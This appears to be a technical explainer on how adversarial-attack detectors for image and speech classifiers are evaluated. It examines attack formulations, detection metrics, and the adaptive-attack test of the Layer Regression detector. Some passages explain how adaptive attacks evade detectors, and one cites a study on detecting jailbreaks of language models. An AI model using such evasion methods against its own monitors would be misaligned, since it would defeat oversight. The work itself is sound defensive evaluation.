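# How well detectors of adversarial attacks hold up against adaptive and physical attacks

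## What attack detectors do and how their detection rates are measured

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output, usually by a change that people hardly notice. For example, faint noise added to a picture of a cat can make an image classifier label it a truck, and a slightly altered recording can make a speech recogniser transcribe a different sentence from the one people hear. Researchers first showed the effect in deep neural networks in 2013. Later defences often tried to make the models themselves resistant, but stronger attacks broke many of them.

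An attack detector labels each input to a model as clean or adversarial before anyone acts on the model's answer, without changing the model itself. The response to an alarm depends on the application. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) mentions an autonomous drone that flies back to base and an online service that uses the alarms to find malicious clients.

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) graded published attack detectors by the detection rates in their original papers. Many are in the top band, 90 to 100%, but the paper notes that several of those have since been bypassed. A detector with a high reported rate can still be bypassed because the rate comes from one experiment and depends on the attacks, threshold and counting rules used in it.

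### The attacker's problem

Let x be a clean input, y its correct label, f the classifier and x′ the altered input. An untargeted attacker wants any x′ for which f(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attacker picks a label t in advance and wants f(x′) = t, which is harder. In both cases the distance between x and x′ must not exceed ε, the perturbation budget. To search efficiently the attacker replaces the yes-or-no condition with a loss L, a number that rises as the model's answer moves away from the correct one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, state the untargeted problem in this form:

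maximise L(f(x′), y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, with x′ a valid image.

Training lowers the same loss by adjusting the network's weights, while the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise it. An attacker with white-box access can see the classifier's internals and so can compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel raises the loss.

The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of the size of the change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an attacker limited by it may change every pixel, but each only slightly. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The L0 norm is the number of altered pixels, regardless of how much each one changed. All three only approximate what a person would notice. For colour images, a common L∞ budget is 8/255, which allows each pixel value to change by up to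 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. *Learning to Verify* (2026) and *GraphRectify* (2026), two papers on attack detectors, both use it. For handwritten digits, many papers allow 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times as much, because a black-and-white digit stays readable under heavy noise. Budgets in different norms can't be compared directly. For example, changing all 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.7.

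With sound, the wrong output has to be a whole phrase to be of much use, since a misspelt word in a transcript gains the attacker little. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text network, with full access to its internals, and counted a success only when the transcript matched the target phrase exactly. They measured the added sound δ in decibels relative to the recording, comparing the peak of one with the peak of the other, which is the L∞ norm on a logarithmic scale. Their attack solves

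minimise ‖δ‖² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t) subject to the relative loudness of δ staying below τ,

where ℓ falls as the transcript approaches the target t, and c sets how much loudness the attacker will trade for success. Each time the search finds a solution it lowers τ and starts again, until no solution remains. On 100 recordings with ten random target phrases each, the attack always succeeded, at a mean of −31 dB. That puts the peak of the added sound at about 3% of the peak of the recording.

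### The attacks by name

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a crude attack that takes little compute. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L).

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, usually from a random starting point, and clips the image back inside the budget after each one. *GraphRectify*, for instance, runs 20 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. PGD owes much of its reputation to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017). They restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images, found that the runs ended at very similar losses, and conjectured that an attack using only gradients would not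 do much better. The basic iterative method (BIM) is nearly the same attack but has no random start.

The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) comes from the same two researchers' earlier paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), and has versions for L0, L2 and L∞. It looks for the smallest change that fools the model, whereas PGD looks for the most damaging change within a fixed size limit. CW minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that stops falling once the target label's score leads all the others by a chosen margin. This margin is called the confidence, and raising it produces larger changes that are harder to undo.

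AutoAttack is a fixed package of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled so that researchers would not have to tune attacks by hand and risk tuning them badly. It contains two self-adjusting versions of PGD, a minimal-change method called FAB, and Square Attack. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers and measured robust accuracy, here the share of test images for which the package finds no adversarial example. The result was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the gap exceeded ten percentage points. They offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. However, it targets only the classifier, so it does not account for an accompanying attack detector unless someone rewrites its objective.

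Query-based attacks don't need the classifier's gradients. The attacker has only black-box access, sending inputs and reading the scores the classifier returns. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) recolours a randomly placed square of pixels, keeps the change only if it moves the loss in the attacker's favour, and uses smaller squares as it goes. Because it doesn't use gradients, it can succeed on models whose gradients are useless to PGD. This condition, called gradient masking, makes weak defences look strong.

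Most experiments use a few public datasets. MNIST has 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, and CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size in 100 classes. The usual version of ImageNet has 1.2 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes. MNIST is by far the easiest of these image sets to defend, and success on it is weak evidence that a defence will work on photographs. LibriSpeech, the standard dataset for speech recognition, has about 1,000 hours of speech from English audiobooks.

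### How attack detectors work

The most direct design treats detection as classification. The designer generates attacks, mixes them with clean inputs and trains a detector to tell them apart, using either the pixels or the internal activity of the model under attack. Aldahdooh and colleagues call this the supervised family. The risk is that the detector learns to recognize only the attacks it was trained on. *FeatureLens* (2025) therefore reports results on the attack used in training separately from results on unseen attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) does the same. Its standard test trains a separate detector for each attack, which assumes the defender knows the attack in advance, while its harder test trains on PGD and tests on four other attacks. Most of the best results in the harder test are on AutoAttack, which is only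 mildly new to a detector trained on PGD because half of its components are versions of PGD.

Other attack detectors learn only from clean data and flag inputs that look unlike it. MagNet (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses ordinary images to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, then checks each input against its rebuilt copy. Attacks can still influence the design of such a detector if its designers try several settings and keep the one that catches the most attacks.

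Another group of detectors alters the input and compares the model's output before and after. This relies on predictions being stable under small changes for clean inputs but not for adversarial examples, which lie in narrow regions that the attacker had to search for. Carlini and Wagner found that random noise too weak to disturb the transcript of a normal recording destroyed the planted phrase in their own adversarial audio. By optimising over the noise as well, they made examples that survived it with about 10 dB more distortion, and examples that survived MP3 compression with about 15 dB more.

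Feature squeezing, by Xu and colleagues, is the best-known attack detector of the comparing kind. It works as follows.

1. Run the classifier on the image x and keep its output, a list of probabilities over the classes.
2. Make simplified copies of the image. One squeezer cuts the number of brightness levels: at 4 bits per colour only 16 levels remain, and the values 200 and 206 both become 204, so a small perturbation vanishes. Another replaces each pixel with the median of a 2 × 2 window. A third averages similar patches from different parts of the image.
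3. Run the same classifier on each copy.
4. For each copy, add up the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities. This L1 distance runs from 0, for identical predictions, to 2, for complete certainty about two different classes.
5. Take the largest distance over all the copies as the image's score.
6. Flag the image if the score exceeds a threshold, set so that no more than 5% of clean training images exceed it.

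In an invented example with three classes, the classifier gives an image probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, and gives the smoothed copy 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The distance between them is 0.75 + 0.75 + 0 = 1.5. This exceeds the paper's CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14, so the system rejects the image. A clean image whose highest probability falls from 0.90 to 0.85 after smoothing scores about 0.1 and passes.

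Feature Squeezing sets its detection threshold using only clean images. However, it chooses its squeezers by testing several combinations and keeping the one that does best across its eleven attacks, so none of those attacks is strictly unseen.

### Detection rates, false alarms and AUROC

Nearly every attack detector gives each input a suspicion score and flags the input if the score is above a threshold. The true positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of adversarial inputs flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a detection rate should be reported with the false positive rate at the same threshold.

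The false positive rate that is tolerable depends on how rare attacks are and how often the detector makes a decision. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector has a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags on average 0.95 attacks and about 500 clean inputs, which is about 526 false alarms for each attack caught. Even at a false positive rate of 0.1%, there would be more than ten. Test sets usually contain as many attacks as clean inputs, so results on them don't show this problem. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026), a study of a surgical robot, describes a monitor that makes 15,850 decisions in an hour of surgery, so a 1% false positive rate would produce nearly 160 false alarms an hour.

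Many papers report AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate across all thresholds, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every adversarial input scores higher than every clean one. AUROC is useful for comparing methods, but it averages detection rates over all false positive rates, most of which no operator would accept.

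Some papers instead give the false positive rate at 95% detection. The tester lowers the threshold until the detector catches 95% of the attacks, then reports the share of clean inputs it also flags, so a lower rate is better.

If clean and adversarial scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, AUROC determines the distance between their means, and that distance determines the other measures. The distance is √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) standard deviations, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This is about 2.90 for an AUROC of 0.98 and 1.19 for 0.80.

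| AUROC (illustration, equal bell curves) | Detection at 5% false positives | Detection at 1% false positives | False positives at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | about 90% | about 72% | about 10% |
| 0.80 | about 32% | about 13% | about 68% |

If scores follow equal bell curves, as the table assumes, a detector with an AUROC of 0.80 misses two attacks in three at a usable threshold. Real scores need not follow bell curves, and the result can be far worse. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied tests that flag jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a language model past its safety rules. Against one family of jailbreaks, a detector had an AUROC of 0.918 but caught only 0.2% of the prompts at a nominal 5% false positive rate. With equal bell curves and the same AUROC, it would have caught more than half. The missed prompts scored above most clean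 ones, but not above the top few per cent that set the threshold. For the same family on another model, raising the false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% raised detection from 11% to 100%. The same arithmetic of scores and thresholds applies to images and sound.

The same study found that false positive rates measured on one set of prompts did not hold on another. It set thresholds to give 5% false positives on a curated set of harmless instructions, then applied them to prompts from real users. For one attack detector, the actual rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. A threshold set on curated test photographs could likewise produce more false positives on images from a camera in everyday use.

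### Which inputs enter the count

Most papers start from clean inputs that the model classifies correctly, attack those, and compute the detection rate only over attacks that fooled the model. Aldahdooh and colleagues define the detection rate this way. *Learning to Verify* does the same for its bypass rate, the share of successful attacks that the attack detector accepts. Failed attacks are left out because they don't harm the model's answer. Leaving them out changes the score, and Xu and colleagues are unusual in reporting the detection rate both with and without them.

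| Feature squeezing | Detection, successful attacks | Detection, failed attacks | False positive rate | AUROC, successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.2% | 20.0% | 4.0% | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 22.2% | 4.9% | 0.957 |
| ImageNet | 85.9% | 25.0% | 8.3% | 0.942 |

On MNIST, FGSM fooled the classifier on only 46 of 100 images, and feature squeezing caught every successful attempt in the test half of the data. If it caught failed FGSM attempts at the 20% rate it showed for failed attacks in general, its detection rate over all attempts would be about 57%. Some papers count all attempts, including *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), which defines its true positive rate over every adversarial input. Such rates can't be compared directly with rates that count only successful attempts. In the ImageNet row, the false positive rate on held-out images was 8.3%, although the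 threshold was set to allow 5%.

The rule of counting only correctly classified inputs can also make the false positive rate look too low, if a paper applies it to the clean test images. Misclassified images often have low-confidence predictions, which tend to shift when the input changes slightly. The ImageNet classifier in the feature squeezing experiments is right about 68% of the time, so excluding its mistakes would remove nearly a third of the clean images, probably those that cause the most false alarms.

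A detection rate also depends on which attacks are included. Feature squeezing's 84.5% on CIFAR-10 pools eleven attacks, six of which are variants of CW. It detects at least 98% of the examples from each CW variant, but only 55% of BIM examples and 20.8% of FGSM examples, and the FGSM figure is based on a few dozen images. The unweighted average for the five non-CW attacks is about 65%. The feature squeezing paper suggests that its squeezers undo small perturbations well and larger ones, such as those made by FGSM, poorly.

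Other attack detectors show the opposite pattern. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) uses CLIP, a ready-made model that matches pictures with captions, and does better on FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack than on CW and DeepFool, another minimal-change attack. The paper attributes this to CLIP reacting to noise, while CW and DeepFool place their changes along the edges in the picture. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports an AUROC on CIFAR-10 of 0.982 for PGD and 0.972 for AutoAttack, against 0.888 for Square Attack and 0.880 for FGSM. Which attacks are easy or hard to detect therefore varies between detectors, and an average over attacks depends heavily on which attacks are included. A stricter rule scores each input by the worst of several attacks.

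When a system can refuse inputs, its robust accuracy depends on whether refusals count as correct. *Provable Adversarial Detection* reports an end-to-end accuracy that counts a clean input as correct if it passes and gets the right label, and an adversarial input as correct if the system blocks it. It also reports accuracy at telling clean inputs from adversarial ones, which for its re-run of feature squeezing is 86.0% on CW and 74.4% on PGD. These figures combine missed attacks with false alarms, so they can't be used to confirm or contradict the detection rates in the original feature squeezing paper.

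### What the attacker knows and how the attack arrives

A static attack tries to fool only the model, while an adaptive attack tries to fool both the model and the attack detector. To build an adaptive attack, attackers usually add a term to their objective so that they search for an input that the model gets wrong and the detector gives a low suspicion score. *GraphRectify* builds all four attacks in its final evaluation this way.

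The term "white-box attack" is confusing here because an attacker can know everything about the model and nothing about the attack detector. Aldahdooh and colleagues treat these two kinds of knowledge separately. In the main feature squeezing experiments, the attacker knows every weight of the classifier but doesn't know about the squeezing, so the attacks are white-box with respect to the classifier and static with respect to the detector. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) also specifies that the method's results are for attackers who don't know about the squeezing.

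Xu and colleagues ran an adaptive test, but only on MNIST. They used another team's attack, which adds the L1 distance between the two predictions to the CW objective. The untargeted version got past both the classifier and the attack detector on 68% of images, though many of the resulting images were badly distorted. When the change to each pixel was limited to 0.3, the success rate fell to 1%. The test covered only one attack on the easiest dataset, and *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) later reported that stronger attack settings get past the joint test with little visible distortion.

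Attacks also differ in how they reach the model. An attacker who can submit a file controls every pixel or sound sample exactly. A physical attack has to pass through a camera or microphone, so it must work despite the effects of printing, distance, lighting or room echo. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists dozens of physical attacks, including printed patches, stickers, projected light and patterned clothing. The usual norms describe these attacks poorly because a patch, for example, is in plain view and the attacker can print anything inside it.

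Physical tests are harder to stage than digital ones, and harder for an attack to survive. Carlini and Wagner had full knowledge of DeepSpeech, but their adversarial audio files stopped working when played through a loudspeaker into a room. Physical tests are not necessarily harder on an attack detector, because a patch optimised against the model alone is still a static attack after printing. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio computed adversarial images on the original network and viewed them through a phone camera, and the classifier still got a significant fraction wrong. Their experiment did not include an attack detector, so it did not test adaptation to one.

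## Layer Regression: what an average score of 0.98 covers

Layer Regression (LR) detects attacks from the internal activity of the model it protects. In *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data*, Mumcu and Yilmaz (2025) call it the first universal method for detecting adversarial examples, because it trains only on clean data and works with any deep network. They tested it against seven attacks on six image classifiers and two datasets, and reported a mean AUROC of 0.98. In all 84 experiments behind that average, the attacker knew the classifier but ignored the detector. When Mumcu and Yilmaz let the attack take LR into account, the AUROC fell to about 0.80.

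### How Layer Regression works

A deep network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which transforms the previous layer's output. The second-to-last layer produces the feature vector, a compact description of the image that the last layer uses to compute class probabilities. Layer Regression (LR) uses a second, much smaller network to predict the feature vector from the outputs of earlier layers, and treats a bad prediction as a sign of attack.

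1. Pick three layers of the classifier, mostly from its early and middle parts.
2. Cut a fixed slice out of each layer's output, because the whole outputs are too large, and join the slices into one list. For the classifier ResNet50 the list has 8,330 numbers.
3. Train the small network, which has two hidden layers, to predict the feature vector from this list. The training uses clean images only and minimises the mean squared error.
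4. For a new image, run the classifier as usual and compare its actual feature vector with the predicted one. The mean squared error is the suspicion score.
5. Flag the image if the score exceeds a threshold, such as a chosen percentile of the scores of clean images.

In an invented example with two features, the small network predicts (2.0, 0.5) for a clean photograph and the classifier produces (2.1, 0.4), so the score is 0.01. An attack barely changes the early layers, so the prediction stays almost the same, but it pushes the actual features to (−0.5, 3.0), and the score rises to 6.25.

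Layer Regression needs a separate small network for each combination of classifier and dataset. For ImageNet, Mumcu and Yilmaz trained these networks on 40,000 of the validation images and tested them on the other 10,000.

### The conjecture behind it

An attacker makes a small change to the pixels and gets a large change in the answer, so the disturbance must grow somewhere on the way through the network. Write a₁(x) for the output of the first layer and aₙ(x) for the output of the last. Mumcu and Yilmaz conjecture that for an adversarial example x′,

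‖a₁(x′) − a₁(x)‖∞ < ‖aₙ(x′) − aₙ(x)‖∞.

If this holds, a predictor that starts from the first layer gets nearly the same input as before and makes nearly the same prediction, but the true output has moved away from that prediction.

An earlier preprint, *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2024), called the inequality a theorem and gave a proof. In the proof, training brings the classifier's output close to the correct label, so an attacker who maximises the loss also drives the output as far as possible from its clean value, while the input moves by at most ε. The proof then needs the change to be larger in the last layer than in the first, but it only states that a perturbation aligned with the network's weights grows from layer to layer, citing the paper that introduced FGSM. The published version calls the inequality a conjecture and explicitly assumes that the first layer's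 output stays close to its clean value.

The new name is right because the inequality is false for some networks. It compares changes in class probabilities, which can't exceed 1, with changes in the first layer's values, which have no fixed limit. For example, some networks are built from ReLU units, which keep positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by 1,000 and dividing the second layer's weights by 1,000 doesn't change such a classifier's answers, but it makes every change in the first layer 1,000 times as large. The inequality then fails for any attack that used to move that layer by more than 0.001.

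Mumcu and Yilmaz avoid this problem in their experimental check by dividing each change by the size of the outputs. With PGD on ResNet50, the relative change was larger in the feature vector than in the first layer. *LAFEAT*, a paper on attacks that target a network's intermediate layers, also found that the features of clean and adversarial images are further apart in deeper layers. The conjecture is plausible as a description of what common attacks do.

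It doesn't guarantee an alarm, though. Suppose the small network's prediction for the clean image is off by e, and the attack moves the true features by D and the prediction by s. By the triangle inequality, the error on the altered image is at least D − e − s, so it is certain to exceed the clean error only if D is greater than 2e + s. An attack that maximizes the loss usually makes D large. But the conjecture doesn't rule out an attacker who knows about LR and keeps D small by stopping as soon as the image crosses into another class, or who shifts the early layers so that the prediction follows the features.

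The argument also doesn't fully support using a threshold, because it compares an altered image only with its own original. A threshold compares the altered image with all other clean images, including those for which the small network predicts badly.

### How 84 scores become 0.98

Three of the six classifiers (VGG19, ResNet50 and InceptionV3) are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. The authors count the other three (ViT, DeiT and LeViT) as transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate them to one another. The table gives LR's mean and lowest AUROC across the seven attacks, based on the three-digit results in the preprint.

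| Classifier | ImageNet, mean | ImageNet, lowest | CIFAR-100, mean | CIFAR-100, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.991 | 0.949 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| ResNet50 | 0.974 | 0.959 | 0.979 | 0.961 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.965 | 0.920 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| ViT | 0.990 | 0.972 | 0.952 | 0.846 |
| DeiT | 0.996 | 0.985 | 0.925 | 0.867 |
| LeViT | 0.981 | 0.936 | 0.970 | 0.931 |

The mean AUROC is 0.982 for ImageNet, 0.970 for CIFAR-100 and 0.976 overall. Of the 84 AUROCs, 45 are 0.99 or higher and 14 are below 0.95. The lowest, 0.846, is for the ANDA attack against ViT on CIFAR-100. If the detector's outputs for clean and attacked images followed bell curves of equal width, Layer Regression would catch about 42% of these ANDA attacks at a 5% false positive rate, compared with about 90% at an AUROC of 0.98.

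A plain mean suits a defender who expects each attack equally often, but real attackers would choose the one that LR detects worst. Averaging only the lowest score for each of the twelve pairs of classifier and dataset gives 0.94. Even this is generous to LR, since an attacker could try all seven attacks on each image and submit the least suspicious result. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends scoring each example by the attack that works best on it.

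The seven attacks also have much in common. BIM, PGD and APGD are closely related (APGD is one of the self-adjusting versions of PGD in AutoAttack). The other four, PIF, VMI, VNI and ANDA, also repeat gradient steps, with refinements meant to help the result carry over to other classifiers. All seven increase the classifier's loss within an L∞ budget, which is the behaviour the conjecture assumes. The list includes no query-based attack and none that, like CW, looks for the smallest sufficient change. Carlini and colleagues point out that running many near-identical attacks adds little. In a supplement, Mumcu and Yilmaz add L2 versions of PGD and APGD on two classifiers, and LR scores 0.95 or 0.96.

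As in most papers, the score covers only clean images the classifier gets right and adversarial images it gets wrong. For VGG19 on ImageNet, this leaves 4,257 of the 10,000 clean test images, so the score excludes any false alarms on the other 5,743.

Mumcu and Yilmaz trained LR without adversarial examples but used attacks to choose its layers. They compared four layer choices for DeiT on CIFAR-100 using PGD and PIF, which are also among the seven test attacks.

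| Layers used to predict the features of DeiT | PGD | PIF |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.697 | 0.744 |
| 5th, 6th and 7th | 0.867 | 0.972 |
| 8th, 13th and 17th | 0.751 | 0.746 |
| Last before the feature vector | 0.567 | 0.521 |

They kept the 5th, 6th and 7th layers. The scores 0.867 and 0.972 reappear unchanged in the main results, so they seem to have chosen the layers using the test images as well as the test attacks. PGD and PIF are not unseen attacks for this classifier, although the other five may be.

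The choice of layers matters a good deal. For DeiT on ImageNet, LR uses the 8th, 13th and 17th layers and never scores below 0.985. A defender who reused those layers for CIFAR-100 would have got about 0.75 on both attacks. The paper also gives a general recipe, which draws three layers at random from the middle three fifths of the network, but the layers it lists don't all follow it. The 13th of 15 layers in ResNet50 and the 15th of 94 in InceptionV3 lie outside that range.

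Such a failure would barely lower the overall mean. If all seven DeiT scores on CIFAR-100 fell to 0.75, the mean would drop from 0.976 to about 0.961.

### Why the runner-up fell from 82.9% to 0.64

The preprint reports a mean AUROC of 97.6% for LR, against 82.9% for the next best defence. The published paper reports 0.98 against 0.64. LR's results are the same in both, so the wider gap comes entirely from the defences it is compared with.

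The runner-up in the preprint was VLAD, an earlier attack detector for video by the same two researchers. It compares the classifier's answer with that of the picture-and-caption model CLIP. VLAD averaged 0.893 on ImageNet and 0.765 on CIFAR-100, for an overall average of 0.829. The published version moves VLAD out of the main table because it takes too much computing time, and tests it instead on 1,000 ImageNet images and three classifiers. The runner-up in the main table is now JPEG compression, at 0.64. The paper says that the 0.64 refers to existing efficient methods, so the claim is accurate, but a reader who sees only the two runner-up scores will think that LR's lead more than doubled.

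The smaller experiment includes a stronger rival, EPS-AD, which uses an image-generating diffusion model to judge how natural an image is under repeated small disturbances. Both EPS-AD and LR average 0.99, with EPS-AD slightly ahead on ResNet50, so LR has no clear lead when judged only on detecting static attacks.

Mumcu and Yilmaz's case for LR over EPS-AD is speed. The classifier has already computed the layers, so LR adds only the small network's own calculation. On a desktop computer with a high-end graphics card, they measured these times per image:

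| Defence | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| LR | 0.0004 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.0382 |
| VLAD | 0.1431 |
| EPS-AD | 2.9998 |

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves 0.033 seconds to process each one. LR would use about 1% of that time, and none of the other three would keep up on this hardware. The paper reports that LR is 1.3 million times faster than EPS-AD, but its own measurements give about 7,500 times. That is still a large practical difference and probably the best argument for the method.

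The rival methods in the main table are weak competition for another reason. Five of the six were designed to clean up an image so that the classifier would label it correctly, not to detect attacks. Mumcu and Yilmaz turned them into detectors by raising an alarm whenever the cleaning changed the classifier's label. This gives a yes or no for each image instead of a graded score, so the AUROC reduces to the average of the detection rate and the share of clean images that pass. Comparing the full probabilities before and after cleaning, as in feature squeezing, would use more information and might have done better.

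#### Scores below 0.5

Feature squeezing, the sixth competing detector, has some scores that look implausibly low. Its AUROC against BIM on VGG19 with CIFAR-100 is 0.006, which the published table rounds to 0.01.

An AUROC of 0.01 means that in 99% of random pairs of one clean and one adversarial image, the detector rates the clean image as more suspicious. The scores separate the two groups almost perfectly but in the wrong order, so flagging the images with the lowest scores would give an AUROC of 0.99, the same as LR's.

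The likely cause is the strength of the attack. An attack that maximises the loss can push an image so far into the wrong class that its squeezed copies get the same near-certain prediction, while squeezing changes the predictions for some clean images near a class boundary. A simple sign error in the code is unlikely, because the same method ranks images correctly for other classifiers, scoring up to 0.93 for ViT on ImageNet.

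Averaging such values hides differences between classifiers. On ImageNet, feature squeezing has a mean AUROC of 0.495, which is close to chance, but the mean is 0.24 for the three convolutional networks and 0.76 for the three transformers. The detector's scores carry a fair amount of information in both groups, but for the convolutional networks they tend to rank clean images above adversarial ones, so the two groups cancel out in the average. The preprint gives a standard deviation of 0.296, which is a sign of this spread, but the published table leaves it out.

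A defender has to decide in advance whether high or low scores are suspicious, and with the usual rule, which Mumcu and Yilmaz used, feature squeezing still fails badly on these attacks. But the 0.50 in the table is for a method whose behaviour depends on the classifier, and a defender who knew that could test for it before use.

### The adaptive test

In the preprint, Mumcu and Yilmaz described an attacker with full access to the classifier as the most challenging case for LR, and left attacks that fool both the classifier and LR to future work. The published version correctly labels the first kind of attack as static and adds two tests.

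One of them uses AutoAttack, against which LR scores between 0.96 and 0.99 on the six classifiers. AutoAttack is not an adaptive test of LR, because its objective has no term for LR's score. Mumcu and Yilmaz note that other researchers have used it as an adaptive test of attack detectors, but they acknowledge in the next paragraph that it is not one.

The AutoAttack test adds little, even as a static test. AutoAttack normally starts with APGD and runs each later attack only on the images the classifier still gets right. An undefended classifier gets few right after APGD, so nearly all the adversarial examples come from APGD. On ImageNet, LR's six scores against AutoAttack match its scores against APGD to two digits.

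The other test is adaptive. Mumcu and Yilmaz ran 200 steps of PGD on ViT with the objective

maximise L(f(x′), y) − λ · R(x′), with λ = 1,

where L is the classifier's loss and R is LR's prediction error, which the attack tries to keep low. As a countermeasure, LR joins its three slices in a random order each time it runs.

| Budget, out of 255 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
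| AUROC of LR | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Mumcu and Yilmaz present an average of 80% as a good result under extremely difficult conditions. But if the scores for clean and attacked inputs followed bell curves of equal width, LR would catch only about a third of the attacks at a 5% false positive rate. LR scores 0.99 against static PGD on the same classifier, so this one adaptive attack removes most of its practical value.

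#### Why the curve should not be flat

More surprisingly, the budget makes no difference in the table. An image that differs from the original by at most 4 in every pixel also differs by at most 128, so a larger budget allows every image a smaller one does, and more. An attacker with a budget of 128 could submit the images found with a budget of 8 and hold LR to 0.78. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to check that attack success rises with the budget. If it ever falls, they write, the attack is probably flawed.

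In other experiments, attacks became more effective as the perturbation budget grew, as expected. In *BlackboxBench* (2023), a comparison of black-box attacks, one attack succeeded 27% of the time at a budget of 1/255 and every time at 32/255. In *DRIFT* (2025), the accuracy of a defended ViT under static PGD fell steadily from 76% at 2/255 to 59% at 20/255.

A stricter check applies at the top of the range. A budget of 128/255 is just over half of the pixel range, so the attacker can turn any picture into the same plain grey one. The classifier then gives every picture the same label, and as Carlini and colleagues note, no defence can do better than random guessing. Carlini (2024) used this argument in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* to spot a faulty evaluation from its graph alone. A paper at a leading security conference had claimed over 60% accuracy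 on MNIST at a budget of half the pixel range, where the maximum is 10% because MNIST has ten classes. Carlini changed one line of the evaluation code and the accuracy fell to 0%.

LR may well flag a plain grey image every time, but a budget of 128/255 also lets the attacker move every pixel at least halfway to its value in any other photograph, and all the way wherever the two values differ by half the range or less. With a large collection of photographs to choose from, the attacker could often turn a picture into something close to an ordinary photograph of another object, which LR should accept. A strong attack at this budget should therefore push the AUROC towards 0.5. The reported value is 0.81, the same as at 4/255, which suggests that the attack missed most of the ways to evade LR that the larger budget allows.

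A flat curve is evidence of a weak attack but not proof, because a curve is also flat when the attack is already near its maximum success. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tested classifiers of medical images and found white-box success between 93% and 100% at every budget from 2/255 to 32/255. That explanation doesn't fit LR, because a stronger attack could push its AUROC well below 0.80. But the same study found that black-box success on convolutional networks stayed between 75.5% and 79.0%, so a curve can also be flat well below the maximum.

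The objective is a more likely explanation. PGD here maximises a weighted sum, and only that sum has to improve with the budget. The classifier's loss can keep rising after the label is wrong, so the attack may use the extra budget to raise the classifier's confidence in the wrong label while LR's error stays the same or grows. A larger λ would direct more of the attack at LR, and so would a loss that stops counting once the label has changed, as in CW. Mumcu and Yilmaz tried only λ = 1. They say they followed the approach of Yang, Gao and colleagues in *What You See Is Not What the Network Infers* (2022), but those researchers attacked their own detector with several objectives.

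The random order of the slices may also have hindered the attack. Three slices have only six possible orders, so an attacker could average the gradient over all six at each step. Carlini and colleagues recommend this kind of averaging for randomised defences, and advise first checking that the attack works with the randomness switched off. Mumcu and Yilmaz don't report doing either, so it is unclear how much of the 0.80 would remain under an attack that accounted for the shuffling. They also don't report how often the adaptive attack fooled the classifier.

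Many papers on attack detectors include no adaptive test, so even one is an improvement. But the result is best read as an upper limit on how well LR does against an informed attacker. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences whose designers had already attempted adaptive tests. Mumcu and Yilmaz call the random ordering promising but ask for further research on attackers who are fully aware of LR.

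None of this applies to the separate test of static PGD at different budgets, where LR's score on ViT also stays the same from 4 to 128. A static attack is not designed to evade LR, so a larger budget only lets it disturb the features more. In the preprint, LR did slightly worse at the smallest budget than at the larger ones, as expected.

### Speech and traffic signs

"Universal" in the title also refers to kinds of data. For speech, Mumcu and Yilmaz attacked one model, Wav2vec, with one attack, FGSM. They trained LR on 2,000 clips from LibriSpeech, used 500 for the experiment and reported an AUROC of 0.99.

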